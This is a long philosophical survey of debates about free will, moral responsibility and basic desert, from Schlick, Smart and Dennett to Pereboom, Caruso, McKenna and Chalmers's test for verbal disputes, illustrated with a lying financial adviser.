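These objections are not equally good. Bonicalzi points out that Schlick needs only the theoretical possibility of influencing someone, which answers the objection about the dead. Campbell had considered this reading and thought it gave up the theory's essential concern with controlling future conduct. He explains the case of the dog by saying its action is just a link in a chain of causes. But a compatibilist can explain it by saying dogs do not understand right and wrong, so the example counts against Schlick without supporting libertarianism. The muddled man is the most damaging case. An adviser who recommends a disastrous fund because he has convinced himself that it will make his clients rich may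 be just as dangerous as the liar and just as responsive to fines, so Schlick's theory gives no reason to blame the liar more.

J. J. C. Smart gave up part of ordinary blame rather than try to explain it. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), he imagines a boy who has not done his homework. If the boy is too stupid to do it, threats and promises will make no difference. If he is lazy, they may, because although his laziness has causes, the schoolmaster's threats are also among the causes of what he does next. This is close to Schlick's account of responsibility and excuses people for the same reason.

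Smart then distinguishes two things people do when they blame. One is grading, as when someone says that an apple is bad or a violinist is out of tune. The other is judging the person, as if he had a freedom that was neither determined nor a matter of chance. Smart thinks no such freedom exists, and that clear-headed people should go on grading each other's characters but stop judging each other. The client can call the adviser dishonest, and doing so may do good by discouraging dishonesty. But she should not think that he could have risen above all the causes that made him dishonest.

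In the later *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, Smart (1984) compares beliefs to maps. A map shows where the swamp is, but the decision to cross it depends on whether the walker prefers dry feet or water birds. Smart holds that ethics is about what to do, given the facts. Applied to the adviser, this view implies that once the client knows why he lied and what would change him, she has no further fact to discover about whether he is truly blameworthy, and she only has to decide how to respond.

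Bennett objects to both Schlick and Smart. Schlick's followers sometimes recommend replacing blame with whatever produces the best results, but they never recommend giving up gratitude and admiration, though the same argument would apply to them. Smart avoids this inconsistency by treating praise and blame alike, but a client who thanks an adviser for turning down a bonus to protect her is doing more than grading him highly. Bennett also notes that people cannot feel gratitude or indignation in order to produce good results. A life with such feelings will therefore include some that do no good, and he takes Strawson to think the feelings are worth having anyway.

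### Dennett on penalties and the rules of the game

Smart would give up judging people and keep the useful part of blame. Daniel Dennett also justifies punishment by its benefits, but he thinks wrongdoers deserve it. His 1984 book *Elbow Room* is subtitled *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*. In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?*, an interview about his book of debates with Gregg Caruso, Dennett says that only the morally significant kinds are worth wanting.

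He does not think that determinism threatens them. Bonicalzi quotes his remark that "a jail without a jailer is not a jail", meaning that impersonal causes do not coerce anyone. This distinguishes ordinary people from Plum in the first two cases, where neuroscientists control him. It is a weaker answer to Pereboom's version with an accidental machine, where no one controls Plum and he still seems blameless.

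Dennett bases responsibility on the competence of a normal adult, who can notice weaknesses in his own thinking and take steps against them. He applies this even to fast, automatic thinking, because reflective adults know that their snap judgements are often wrong and are negligent if they do nothing about it. He also thinks that adults generally want others to treat them as responsible, not to excuse them from the moral realm.

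Dennett thinks bad luck is a poor excuse. A drunk driver may get home safely or may kill a child who happened to be in the road. If he kills the child, he is responsible, because he knew that such things happen. Dennett also argues that a footballer cannot escape a red card by blaming his childhood. By playing, he holds himself responsible under the rules, and if he gets the card he deserves it. The rules themselves need to be justified, and Dennett justifies them by what they make possible. He says that a law without a penalty "is just a suggestion", and that even a scheme for quarantining dangerous offenders would have to punish those who refused to cooperate.

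He still wants as little punishment as possible. He favours pardons, and says that South Africa excused people without denying that they were responsible when it dealt with the crimes of apartheid. A regulator could treat the adviser the same way. The adviser deserves the fine because he is a competent adult who knew the rules of his profession and could have guarded against his own greed, but the regulator might reduce it out of mercy.

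The comparison with sport shows how someone can deserve a penalty without any special metaphysical freedom, but this kind of desert involves little. If a league banned green boots, a player who wore them would deserve the penalty under the rules, but nobody would think him a worse person or think it good that he suffers. Players also choose to take part, and the worst a referee can do is send them off, whereas nobody chooses to live under the criminal law, which can take away decades of a person's life. Dennett can reply that most people have good reason to want such a law. That supports having it, but it is less clear that it justifies the punishment to an offender whose circumstances made the law much harder for him to obey than for others.

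In *Elbow Room*, Dennett suggests that luck evens out. A head start of a few yards hardly matters in a marathon, since every runner will have plenty of good and bad breaks before the finish. But early advantages in life often lead to further advantages. A child who learns self-control at home will probably do better at school and meet fewer temptations afterwards. Luck may never even out for people at the bottom, and the law punishes them most.

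### Vargas on the concept people have and the one they need

Dennett writes as if people had always meant something like his kind of free will, or at least ought to have. Manuel Vargas treats these as separate claims, first diagnosing how people think about responsibility and then prescribing how they should. In *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, McCormick (2013) counts Smart's 1961 paper among the forerunners of this view. According to McCormick, a revisionist must show that the common concept is implausible in some important respect, explain why people should revise it rather than drop it, and say what the revised concept should be.

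Vargas argues that the common concept of responsibility includes libertarian requirements, such as alternatives that determinism would exclude, and that there is little reason to think human beings meet them. He would keep the concept because people use it to decide whom to praise and blame, and this practice makes them better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. In his 2013 book *Building Better Beings*, he justifies the practice by this improvement in people's agency. This aim is narrower than Schlick's, since a practice that produced good behaviour through fear would not achieve it.

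On the revised concept, someone is responsible if he can recognise the relevant moral considerations and govern his conduct by them. He deserves blame if he has this ability and still shows too little regard for others, and he is exempt if he lacks it. Vargas stresses that people may have the ability in some circumstances and lack it in others. The adviser is to blame because he could see that his client was relying on him and could have acted on that, in the ordinary sense in which he acts on such considerations with his friends. If he had spent his whole career in a firm where everybody regarded lying to clients as normal, Vargas would want to know how far this had weakened his ability to see what was wrong with it.

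McCormick raises what she calls the normativity-anchoring problem. Most philosophers defend a theory of responsibility by showing that it fits people's considered intuitions. Vargas cannot rely on this, because he thinks those intuitions may be mistaken about what responsibility is. He appeals instead to the value of the agency that the practice promotes. But we cannot infer how to treat a particular person just from the fact that something is valuable. Even if it is excellent for people to become more sensitive to moral considerations, the client may still wonder what this has to do with whether she should blame the adviser.

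McCormick's own solution is to trust one class of intuitions after all, widespread judgements about concrete cases that arouse strong feeling. She argues that moral theory in general depends on similar judgements, and that we should trust both kinds or neither. Skeptics are unlikely to agree, since they think anger at a wrongdoer leads people to overlook the causes of what he did. But her proposal reveals a gap in Vargas's theory, which otherwise gives no reason for blaming the adviser that concerns the adviser himself.

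### Useful or deserved?

The same complaint applies to anyone who defends blame by its effects. Even if blaming the adviser would reform him, warn other clients and keep his colleagues honest, these benefits would not show that he deserves blame. Similarly, an offer of a million pounds to believe that the earth is flat would give you a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it is true.

The gap is easiest to see when it would be useful to blame an innocent person. Suppose the adviser has disappeared, and news of his lie has started a panic that will ruin thousands of his firm's clients. If the firm publicly blames a colleague who handled the paperwork but knew nothing about the lie, the panic will end, and fear will make the other advisers more careful. By Schlick's definition, the colleague is not responsible, because his motives did not lead to the lie. But Schlick ties responsibility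 to motives because punishing the person whose motives led to an act usually does some good, and in this case punishing the colleague would do more.

The standard reply is Rawls's two-level view, on which good effects justify the practice of blame and the rules of the practice justify each act within it. So a judge may not convict the colleague just because a conviction would be useful. Ross (1975) also argues, in *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment*, that the conditions under which a system finds someone guilty are adapted to the practical consequences of a guilty verdict, so practical considerations shape the judgement even if nobody mentions them. Vargas can use Rawls's reply, since he too justifies the practice as a whole and not each act of blame.

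It works well against the idea of punishing innocent people as a policy. Rawls imagined an institution that let officials frame an innocent person whenever they thought it best for society. Nobody would know whether the people it punished had done anything wrong, everyone would have reason to fear being next, and the officials could abuse their power almost without limit. Such an institution would probably do far more harm than good, so there are good practical reasons for a rule against it, and that rule protects the colleague.

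But the firm might be sure that it could blame him just once, that nobody would find out, and that thousands of people would keep their savings. Rawls would say that someone who takes part in a practice has no authority to make exceptions of this kind. A batter in baseball cannot ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole. Smart disagreed. He thought that if the point of a rule is to produce good results, keeping it when one knows that breaking it would produce better ones is a kind of rule worship. He accepted, unhappily, that his view might in principle require injustice to an innocent man.

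The comparison with baseball is also more convincing for judges than for people in private life. A judge holds an office whose rules define what he may do, but the client holds no office when she resents someone. Strawson's account fits her case better, because resentment is a response to ill will. If she knows that the colleague showed her none, she can pretend to resent him, but resentment would not be appropriate however much good it did.

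The most useful rules may also fail to protect the innocent. Dennett mentions strict liability for pharmacists, who cannot plead bad luck if they hand over the wrong medicine. He thinks the rule encourages them to take every precaution. It may well do so, but it also penalises the occasional pharmacist who took every precaution and was not at fault. She deserves the penalty under the rules, and the rules have good effects, so both levels of the justification are satisfied, yet most people would say that she does not deserve blame.

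H. L. A. Hart's theory of punishment, which Bonicalzi describes as mixed, deals with the innocent colleague more directly. Good effects are the reason for having the institution of punishment, but a separate principle of fairness limits punishment to people who have broken the law. This explains why blaming the colleague would be wrong even if it saved thousands of people from ruin. But the principle does not come from the effects of the practice, so a philosopher who adopts it accepts that just punishment does not rest on effects alone.

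It also does not establish that the guilty ought to suffer. A hard incompatibilist can also hold that it is unfair to punish people for what they did not do. On the two-level view, the adviser deserves blame much as the footballer deserves his red card, because he broke a rule worth having. If blaming liars stopped doing any good, this reason for saying he deserves blame would disappear, even though his lie would be the same.

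## Is basic desert what the parties disagree about?

Skeptics don't object to desert that rests on a useful practice. They deny basic desert, and many of them think the free will debate is only about basic desert. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, argue that nothing else could explain why the two sides disagree. Skeptics already grant that a regulator may have good reason to fine the adviser who lied to his client, if only to deter other advisers. If compatibilists meant no more than this when they called him responsible, incompatibilists would have nothing to object to.

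Part of the debate is about basic desert. Fischer thinks people could deserve praise and blame in the basic sense even if determinism were true, and he finds surprisingly little else that divides him from Pereboom. Caruso and Morris also quote Susan Wolf, a compatibilist who thinks the problem of free will has always been partly about whether angry blame can be justified. Randolph Clarke, a libertarian, holds that responsible agents truly deserve such responses, and that good consequences could not justify them in the same way.

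Other compatibilists fit the description less well. In an essay of his own, Morris points out that many of them argue for free will without mentioning desert. Hobbes and Hume thought people were free if they could do what they willed and nothing stopped them, and Frankfurt's best-known essay on freedom of the will does not discuss desert. But philosophers who leave desert out may still care about it. Morris's present-day example is Eddy Nahmias, who wrote in 2014 that the free will worth discussing consists of the powers a person needs to deserve blame or praise, punishment or reward.

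Dennett fits this account of the debate worst. He defends just deserts but justifies them by their consequences, and he agrees with Waller that we should abandon "guilt-in-the-eyes-of-God". Caruso and Morris conclude that philosophers who share Dennett's view should stop saying that people have free will. They also present their definition as neutral and acceptable to virtually everyone. It is neutral between Fischer and Pereboom, but it makes Dennett a skeptic without refuting anything he believes. Basic desert is therefore part of the debate, but skeptics redefine the debate when they say that it is the only issue.

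### Three tests of basic desert

Pereboom defines basic desert mostly by what it does not rest on, namely good effects and agreements. A compatibilist who accepts his definition must hold that the adviser deserves blame even if blaming him would do no good. Only some versions of the definition specify that this blame must hurt, and a compatibilist who accepts one of those has more to defend.

Galen Strawson's test is whether it at least makes sense to suppose that some people could justly suffer eternal torment in hell while others enjoy eternal bliss in heaven. Nobody has to believe in hell or think that anyone actually deserves it, but a compatibilist would have to defend the idea that someone could deserve endless suffering for what they did in one short life. Caruso and Morris point out that a person might reject this idea only because they think nobody could deserve so much pain, and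 still think that people in a deterministic world deserve blame.

Caruso and Morris therefore keep the afterlife but make it finite. They imagine two deterministic universes. In one, Maya considers stealing a car and steals it. In the other, Marina considers it and decides not to. Both women meet the conditions for free action set by Hume, Frankfurt, Fischer and Wallace. They act differently only because their universes began differently. An all-knowing judge, who created neither the women nor their universes, must now decide how to treat them, and his decision will not affect what anyone does or thinks afterwards. Caruso and Morris believe that he should treat both women the same way. They say a compatibilist has to explain why he may treat them differently.

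People may oppose retribution in real courts because courts make mistakes or punish too harshly. Neither reason applies to an all-knowing judge, who makes no mistakes and can make the difference in treatment as small as he likes.

The answers are still hard to interpret. Someone who approves of treating the women differently need not think that anyone deserves to suffer, because the judge could give Marina a small reward and leave Maya alone. Someone who disapproves may just think it cruel to punish people when no good can come of it. A libertarian could hold that view about punishment too, and a person who holds it might still believe that Maya deserves the car owner's resentment.

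Caruso and Morris doubt that this last position makes sense. They ask how someone could be an appropriate target of resentment without reward or punishment being appropriate, and they cite Joel Feinberg's proposal that blame is a form of punishment. They add that incompatibilists could accept any kind of responsibility unconnected to reward or punishment. But Pereboom wants people to give up resentment because he thinks it presupposes basic desert. So the two sides can disagree about resentment even when nobody proposes to punish anyone.

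### Vargas and Pereboom on "desert"

Morris reports that McKenna, a compatibilist, complained in 2009 that he had "no clear sense" of what anyone in the debate meant by desert. An exchange between Vargas and Pereboom supports his complaint. When Pereboom claimed that the debate concerns responsibility in the basic desert sense, Vargas answered that this was "exactly the sense" that should concern them. Pereboom replied that it was not clear they meant the same thing.

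Vargas and Pereboom probably do not disagree about basic desert. Within the practice of praise and blame, Vargas can say that an adviser deserves blame just because he knowingly lied. But Vargas justifies the practice as a whole by its effects, which Pereboom's notion of basic desert rules out. If the practice stopped improving anyone, the adviser would no longer deserve blame on Vargas's theory, though he could still deserve it in the basic sense. *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (McKenna 2019) accordingly counts Vargas's theory as one of nonbasic desert.

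### Could the debate do without basic desert?

Pereboom thinks that once we set basic desert aside, responsibility is so obviously compatible with determinism that there is nothing left to debate. McKenna (2019) argues in *The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* that the debate could continue, because some philosophers justify blame in other ways but still think it requires a substantial kind of freedom. R. Jay Wallace holds that it is unfair to blame people who lack the power of reflective self-control. James Lenman asks which rules about blame and excuses people could reasonably agree to. On either approach, the client can ask whether she may blame the adviser if he could not have told the truth, without assuming that his discomfort would be a good thing.

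McKenna also worries that basic desert may be indefensible for reasons unrelated to free will. It may imply that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer, which may be false however free they are. If so, and if the debate were only about basic desert, the debate would have rested on a mistake from the start.

Nelkin (2019), in *Desert, Free Will, and Our Moral Responsibility Practices*, agrees that we can justify blame by appealing to free will without mentioning desert, but she thinks our practices involve desert anyway. Resentment arguably commits us to ideas about what people deserve, and whether it is reasonable to blame someone may depend on what they deserve. McKenna replies in *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* (2019) that reasonableness need not involve desert. It is unreasonable to expect a toaster or a toddler to work out your taxes, but not because of anything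 they deserve. The example is only partly convincing, because a rebuke can hurt a tax adviser but not a toaster. A client who rebukes her adviser seems to need a stronger justification than that she was not asking the impossible.

Pereboom objects that fairness, if it rests on nothing further, is just basic desert under another name. To separate them, McKenna imagines that God creates a single person, Zappa, who makes great works of art but also defiles some of the natural beauty God made. McKenna suggests that Zappa might deserve God's praise and blame, but that it makes no sense to ask whether they are fair when there is nobody to compare him with. This is doubtful, because if God had forced Zappa to do the damage, it would be unfair to punish him for it even though he was alone. McKenna's better reply is that Wallace's principles only set out when blame would not be unfair, and do not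 imply that there is anything good about the harm it does. He concedes that Pereboom may be right about fairness, but thinks Lenman's theory would still support his own case.

Pereboom also questions what the two sides would have in common without basic desert. McKenna answers that both are talking about our actual practices of blame, and that they disagree about whether determinism would undermine them. Pereboom replies that even a skeptic might endorse those practices if their effects were good enough. McKenna grants this but says the skeptic would only be recommending that we act as if people were blameworthy. McKenna wants a justification on which at least some of our judgements about blame are true.

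Menges's analysis of basic desert in *Responsibility, Free Will, and the Concept of Basic Desert* (2022) helps show how much would be left to argue about. Menges thinks that someone who basically deserves blame has forfeited his claim that others not blame him, and that there is also a positive reason to blame him. In his example, Malfoy knowingly steps on people's feet. He admits that he deserves their blame, but demands that they stop blaming him and apologize for it. The demand is odd because people who deserve blame are in no position to complain about it.

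Wallace's principles concern only whether the wrongdoer can complain, which is what Pereboom's story about Professor Plum calls into question. The manipulated Plum seems to have a legitimate complaint against anyone who berates him for the murder, whether or not his suffering would be good in some way. McKenna is therefore right that the debate could continue without the claim that there is a positive reason to blame, though a skeptic could fairly reply that it would be much the same debate.

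### Guilt, resentment and punishment

The adviser might deserve to feel guilty, to face his client's resentment, or to pay a fine or go to prison. These need different justifications, and a compatibilist can defend one without defending the others.

Resentment is the easiest to justify if the client keeps it to herself. Pamela Hieronymi and Peter Graham argue that feeling resentment is not a sanction, and that it is appropriate if it represents the other person correctly, just as fear of a tiger is appropriate because tigers are dangerous. In one of Graham's examples, someone is torturing Sam while Adam watches through a window, unable to help. A smile of delight spreads across Adam's face. He can't control it any more than he could control a blush, but it seems entirely appropriate for Sam to resent him. On this view, even the manipulated Plum is a fitting target of resentment, because he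 showed White ill will.

Carlsson, in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, objects that this does not settle whether the client may express her resentment. A scolding can hurt, and the truth of what she thinks of the adviser is not enough to justify hurting him. Yet Carlsson does not believe that wrongdoers fundamentally deserve a scolding. Suppose John and Paul have committed equally serious crimes and receive the same rebuke, which devastates John but leaves Paul indifferent. If they are equally blameworthy, they deserve to suffer equally, but the rebuke makes only John suffer.

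Carlsson concludes that blameworthy people deserve guilt, which he understands as the pain of recognising what one has done. Guilt is always painful, whereas a rebuke may not be. In his view, to be blameworthy just is to deserve to feel guilty. Expressing blame is usually fair because it tends to produce the guilt that the wrongdoer already deserves. Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, adds a reason why wrongdoers deserve guilt. They owe it to those they have wronged to appreciate the significance of what they did, and they cannot do this without feeling guilty.

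Nelkin suggests that wrongdoers deserve harm, whereas blame needs only to be fitting. A person can be blamed without being harmed, because some people don't mind being blamed and a few enjoy it. McKenna does not see this as a problem. A runner who wins a race still deserves the prize even if a piano falls on her as she walks to the podium. Similarly, McKenna can say that Paul deserved blame that would hurt him but did not get it.

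Punishment is harder to justify than blame. According to McKenna, blame can damage a person's social relationships, freedom to live as they wish and emotional stability. But the client need not intend any of this harm when she blames the adviser, since she may only want an answer from him. Someone who punishes him intends to harm him, and may take away his money or liberty. So a compatibilist can say that the adviser deserves his client's anger without saying that he deserves prison.

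### Can it be good that blame hurts?

McKenna defends basic desert only for blame. He proposes that it is good for blame to harm a blameworthy person in limited ways, and not only as a means to something else, and that this gives us a reason to blame them. He compares two worlds in which someone makes a hurtful racist remark. In one, she suffers no harm as a result. In the other, people who blame her make her social life harder for a while and leave her somewhat shaken. McKenna thinks the second world is better because she gets what she deserves.

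Pereboom doubts that harm can be good in this way. The pain of a vaccination may be necessary for health, but it is not part of being healthy. McKenna answers with the example of grief. Grief hurts, but something would be missing from the life of a person who felt none when their mother died. Nelkin's criticism suggests the reply that only the love is good, not the pain that comes with it. McKenna thinks we cannot separate the two, because the pain itself expresses love and the value belongs to the whole.

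The comparison with grief works better for guilt than for blame from other people. The adviser's guilt would express concern for his client, much as grief expresses love. If his colleagues avoid him, this may hurt because he cares what they think of him morally, as McKenna supposes. But it may also hurt just because he is lonely or misses a promotion, and that pain would express no concern for anyone he had wronged.

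McKenna's book *Responsibility and Desert* has since extended his defence to punishment, according to Piovarchy's (2025) review of the same title. McKenna thinks that punishment too should aim at guilt. When a wrong is serious enough, we may press the point by imposing conditions that a guilty person would accept as deserved. Piovarchy doubts that we can force a point on people against their protests while respecting them as partners in a conversation. He also asks why punishment should continue once the offender feels the right kind of guilt. Unless McKenna can answer this, his view seems to give no reason to keep punishing a prisoner who sincerely repents on the first day.

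### Do the skeptics' arguments reach deserved guilt?

McKenna intends his account of deserved blame to be neutral between skeptics and their opponents, and Carlsson does not specify what kind of control a person needs to deserve guilt. They offer compatibilists a modest form of basic desert to defend, but do not try to show that anyone in a deterministic world would deserve anything in this sense. Nelkin proposes conditions, which concern the quality of the opportunity a wrongdoer had. Skeptics will ask whether an opportunity can be good enough when factors beyond a person's control determine how they use it.

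The manipulation argument can also be used against the modest form. Carlsson holds that people deserve to suffer only for what was under their control, and guilt is a kind of suffering. Suppose Plum learns about the neuroscientists' button. A friend could agree that Plum killed White out of selfishness and still tell him that he should not feel guilty. If nothing relevant separates Plum's situation from ordinary wrongdoing in a deterministic world, the friend could say the same to the adviser. Pereboom would accept this and hope that both men felt regret instead.

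But the argument depends on a firm judgement about Plum, which is harder to reach about guilt than about prison. It seems plainly unjust to imprison him for years, merely because he supposedly deserves it, for a decision that the neuroscientists ensured. It is less clear that he would be wrong to feel guilty, and if he felt no pain at all about White's death, we might think worse of him. Pereboom can reply that regret, which is also painful, would be enough. The only disagreement about Plum's feelings would then be whether he should think he deserves the pain. Galen Strawson's regress argument is also weaker as an objection to deserving a guilty conscience than as an objection to deserving hell.

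We can adapt the test of the all-knowing judge to fit this modest form of desert. Suppose the judge's only power is to make Maya feel guilty for a minute about the car she stole, after which Maya will cease to exist. Caruso and Morris would still object, because they reject any difference in treatment between her and Marina, however slight. A compatibilist who follows Carlsson could say that Maya deserves that minute of guilt without having to defend hell, prison or revenge.

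## Testing whether the dispute is merely verbal

A compatibilist who says Maya deserves a minute of guilt plainly disagrees with Caruso and Morris. It is less clear whether Dennett does. He says people have free will and can deserve punishment, and Caruso says they have no free will and never deserve it, yet both reject retribution. They may hold much the same view and describe it in different words.

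David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal. It starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Some people say that the man goes round the squirrel and others say that he doesn't. James pointed out that the man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

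Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and partly verbal if it arises only partly for that reason. Parties can disagree about an expression's meaning even when it has the same meaning for both of them. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false which she believed to be true. One says she lied, because he wrongly thinks that any false statement is a lie, and the other says she didn't. "Lie" may have its usual meaning for both of them, and the first may correct himself on reflection, but the dispute is still verbal because they agree about what Sue did.

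The same sentence can give rise to both verbal and factual disputes, so whether a dispute is verbal depends on the particular people having it. If two people agree that the man circled some animal, but one of them thinks it was a mouse, their disagreement over "The man goes round the squirrel" is factual. Chalmers therefore asks whether a particular compatibilist and a particular incompatibilist are having a verbal dispute, rather than whether the free will debate as a whole is verbal.

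His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Bar the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without that word which the parties still disagree about, and which is part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about.

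The remaining disagreement must be part of the original one, because two people can nearly always find something to disagree about. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would also agree that the old one was true, and likewise if they agreed that the new one was false. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they can bar that word too and start again.

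### Barring "free will"

Suppose determinism is true and an adviser lies to a client to earn a bonus. Dennett would say that the adviser lied of his own free will, and Pereboom would disagree. If we bar the term "free will", Dennett can still say that the adviser is morally responsible for the lie, and Pereboom can deny it. Chalmers would count this as a first sign that the disagreement is real. But two such philosophers might agree that determinism leaves room for some degree of responsibility and rules out a higher degree, such as one that would make retributive punishment deserved. They would then disagree only about whether "free will" requires the higher degree.

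When each side defines freedom differently, Chalmers gives the definitions different names. For example, freedom-1 could be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom-2 the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties might still disagree about whether responsibility requires freedom-2, or whether freedom-1 is what people really value. Even if they agree on all this, one of them may insist that there is a further question about which is really freedom. Chalmers thinks this can only be a question about how people use the word or what concept they have in mind. Linguists and psychologists can study that, but he thinks it would be fetishistic to care about the answer for its own sake.

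In a footnote he applies the test to actual philosophers. He suggests that Smart and Pereboom may agree in substance about moral responsibility and differ only over "free will", whereas P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may really disagree about moral responsibility. He thinks the more important question for Fischer and van Inwagen is what a person could have done. He offers no argument for these pairings, but we can check some of them by barring a second word.

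### Barring "responsible"

If we bar "responsible", we should also bar "blameworthy" and "deserve", because they could bring back the same ambiguity. Still supposing that determinism is true, we can replace these words with four plain sentences about the adviser: "He could have told the truth given exactly the same past and laws", "He responded to reasons", "Blaming him does good", and "He should suffer even if no good comes of it".

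Dennett can answer no to the first sentence and still say that the adviser could have told the truth, since the adviser would have done so if someone had been recording the call. In a passage quoted by Skeptic Ink, Dennett says that in real life "could have done otherwise" never means that one could replay exactly the same tape and get a different result. Miessler, in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*, quotes his comparison with a car. A driver doing 60 miles an hour may truthfully say that the car can do 80, but it can do so only if she presses harder on the accelerator, not in precisely the same conditions.

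Dennett's other answers come from *Just Deserts*, in which he debates Caruso. Both reject retributivism there, which Caruso describes as the view that a wrongdoer's basic desert is enough to justify punishment. The last row of the table combines retributivism with compatibilism and does not represent any particular philosopher. Fischer's answer about suffering comes from Morris, who cites him as a compatibilist who seems to accept retributive responsibility in a deterministic world.

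| | Could have told the truth, given the same past and laws | Responded to reasons | Blaming him does good | Should suffer even if no good comes of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | No | Yes | Yes, if it protects people, reconciles them or improves him | No | Pereboom |
| Smart | No | Yes, since threats and promises could have influenced him | Yes, if it discourages lying | No | Smart's 1961 paper |
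| Dennett | No, but this is not what "could" means in real life | Yes | Yes, as part of a useful practice | No | Skeptic Ink; Dennett and Caruso |
| Fischer | No, though he may have been able to in some other sense | Yes | Perhaps, but his responsibility does not depend on it | He may deserve to, since determinism does not rule it out | Fischer's *Precis of My Way*; Morris |
| Compatibilist defender of basic desert | No | Yes | Perhaps, but it is not needed | Yes | Dennett and Caruso |

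Under determinism, the answer to the first sentence is no by definition. A libertarian would agree, and add that determinism is false. The sentence therefore doesn't test what van Inwagen and his compatibilist critics disagree about, which is whether the adviser might have had the power to tell the truth even though the past or the laws would have been different if he had used it.

Pereboom, Smart and Dennett give nearly the same answers, which supports what Chalmers says about Smart and Pereboom. Smart and Pereboom do disagree elsewhere, since Smart accepted that his principles might require injustice to an innocent person, while Pereboom limits how far a state may use one person to deter others. But a utilitarian and a defender of rights could disagree about this even if both believed in free will.

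Pereboom and Fischer disagree in substance. Even if they used another word for "deserve", they would still disagree about whether the adviser could deserve to suffer.

The Strawsons are harder to compare. If Galen Strawson denied only that anyone could deserve hell, he would hardly disagree with his father, P. F. Strawson, who never claimed that anyone could. But P. F. Strawson defended more than hurt feelings, since in a passage Morris quotes, he treats a readiness to accept the offender's suffering as belonging with the whole range of reactive attitudes. If Galen thinks it is unjust to make people suffer for acts that stem from a character they did not choose, he and his father disagree about how to treat people as well as about what to call them.

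The results depend on which sentences we choose. A believer in a modest form of desert might answer no to the last sentence if "suffering" means prison, and yes if it means feeling guilty. Someone who tried only the prison version might wrongly conclude that this person's dispute with Pereboom was verbal. Showing that two philosophers disagree in substance takes only one suitable sentence, so it is much easier than showing that they don't.

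### Dennett and Caruso

*Just Deserts* (2021), a debate between Dennett and Caruso, begins with a disagreement about control. Caruso says that factors beyond our control ultimately make us who we are. Dennett replies that the past does not control anybody, because it would have to monitor our behaviour and adjust its interventions, which is nonsense. If we bar the word "control", little of this disagreement remains. Both accept that the adviser's greed has causes he did not choose, and that a normal adult can respond to reasons in ways that someone with a severe mental illness cannot.

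Caruso then asks whether Dennett's kind of desert could justify retributive punishment. Dennett says no, but thinks blame can still be based on what someone did. In his example, you make him a promise on Monday, he relies on it, and on Friday he finds that you have broken it without an excuse. He thinks you deserve some negative consequence, because people need to be able to count on each other and because autonomous adults have tacitly accepted that others will hold them to account. He asks what basic desert would add if this isn't it. It would add a justification that is independent of what people need and what they have accepted, and neither Dennett nor Caruso believes there is one.

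In a review of the book, Maarten Boudry describes a recurring pattern in which Dennett offers an everyday version of a concept, Caruso objects that it is not the more basic one, and Dennett answers that the more basic one is a phantom nobody needs. Much of the time, neither denies what the other asserts.

Caruso himself says, in remarks quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Gregg Caruso on free will, the justice system, prisons* (2020), that Dennett too rejects responsibility in the basic desert sense. Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes that blog, wondered how Caruso could tell, since Coyne had once spent three hours in a car with Dennett arguing over whether people are morally responsible, with Dennett insisting that they are. Coyne's own view is that we must hold people responsible, but not morally responsible. Much of their argument may well have been about the meaning of "morally".

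Dennett had already allowed for this possibility in his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*. He suggested that some hard determinists might conclude that free will as they understood it did not exist, but that something rather like it did and supported their moral convictions. Their view would then perhaps be "only terminologically different" from his. Jerry Fodor replies in *Why would Mother Nature bother*, published in the London Review of Books, that if the difference is only terminological, Dennett is as close to denying free will as these hard determinists are to accepting it. Fodor wants the freedom that Eve supposedly had when she bit the apple, and he thinks Dennett promises this freedom but provides something else.

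Dennett later considered giving up the term "free will". Why Evolution Is True's *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014) quotes his explanation that the everyday concept has two criteria that hardly fit together. Free will is supposed to be morally important, and it is supposed to be something that no determined choice could have. He had always put the first criterion ahead of the second, but then he met scientists who did the reverse and cheerfully said that of course they had no free will and that this had nothing to do with morality. They advised him to leave the term to the libertarians and ask whether science threatens moral competence, which is roughly what following Chalmers's method would involve. Dennett remarked that their advice was a proposal about which camp gets to define the term.

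In his foreword to *Just Deserts*, Pereboom says that Dennett and Caruso are close in substance on the basics of the free will debate but differ over manipulation arguments and the treatment of criminals. He is not sure whether they differ about criminals because only Dennett justifies punishment in terms of desert, or for some other reason.

Chalmers's requirement that one disagreement be part of another is useful for assessing the sentence "People behave better under a system that includes punishment." Dennett accepts this claim, and told Tufts Now that parents who speak of "consequences" instead of punishment are practising misplaced verbal diplomacy. Caruso doubts it. He would often rather express disappointment and ask a child why she made a particular choice, as teachers do when they discuss a student's painting.

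Suppose Dennett persuaded Caruso that punishment works better. Caruso still would not say that anyone deserves it, because he already thinks that good effects can justify punishment without desert. Now suppose Caruso persuaded Dennett that families and courts do better without punishment. Dennett would lose his main reason for saying that wrongdoers deserve it, and the two would probably agree about desert. Their disagreement about what works is real, but because settling it in Dennett's favour would not end the dispute about desert, it does not meet Chalmers's condition for being part of that dispute.

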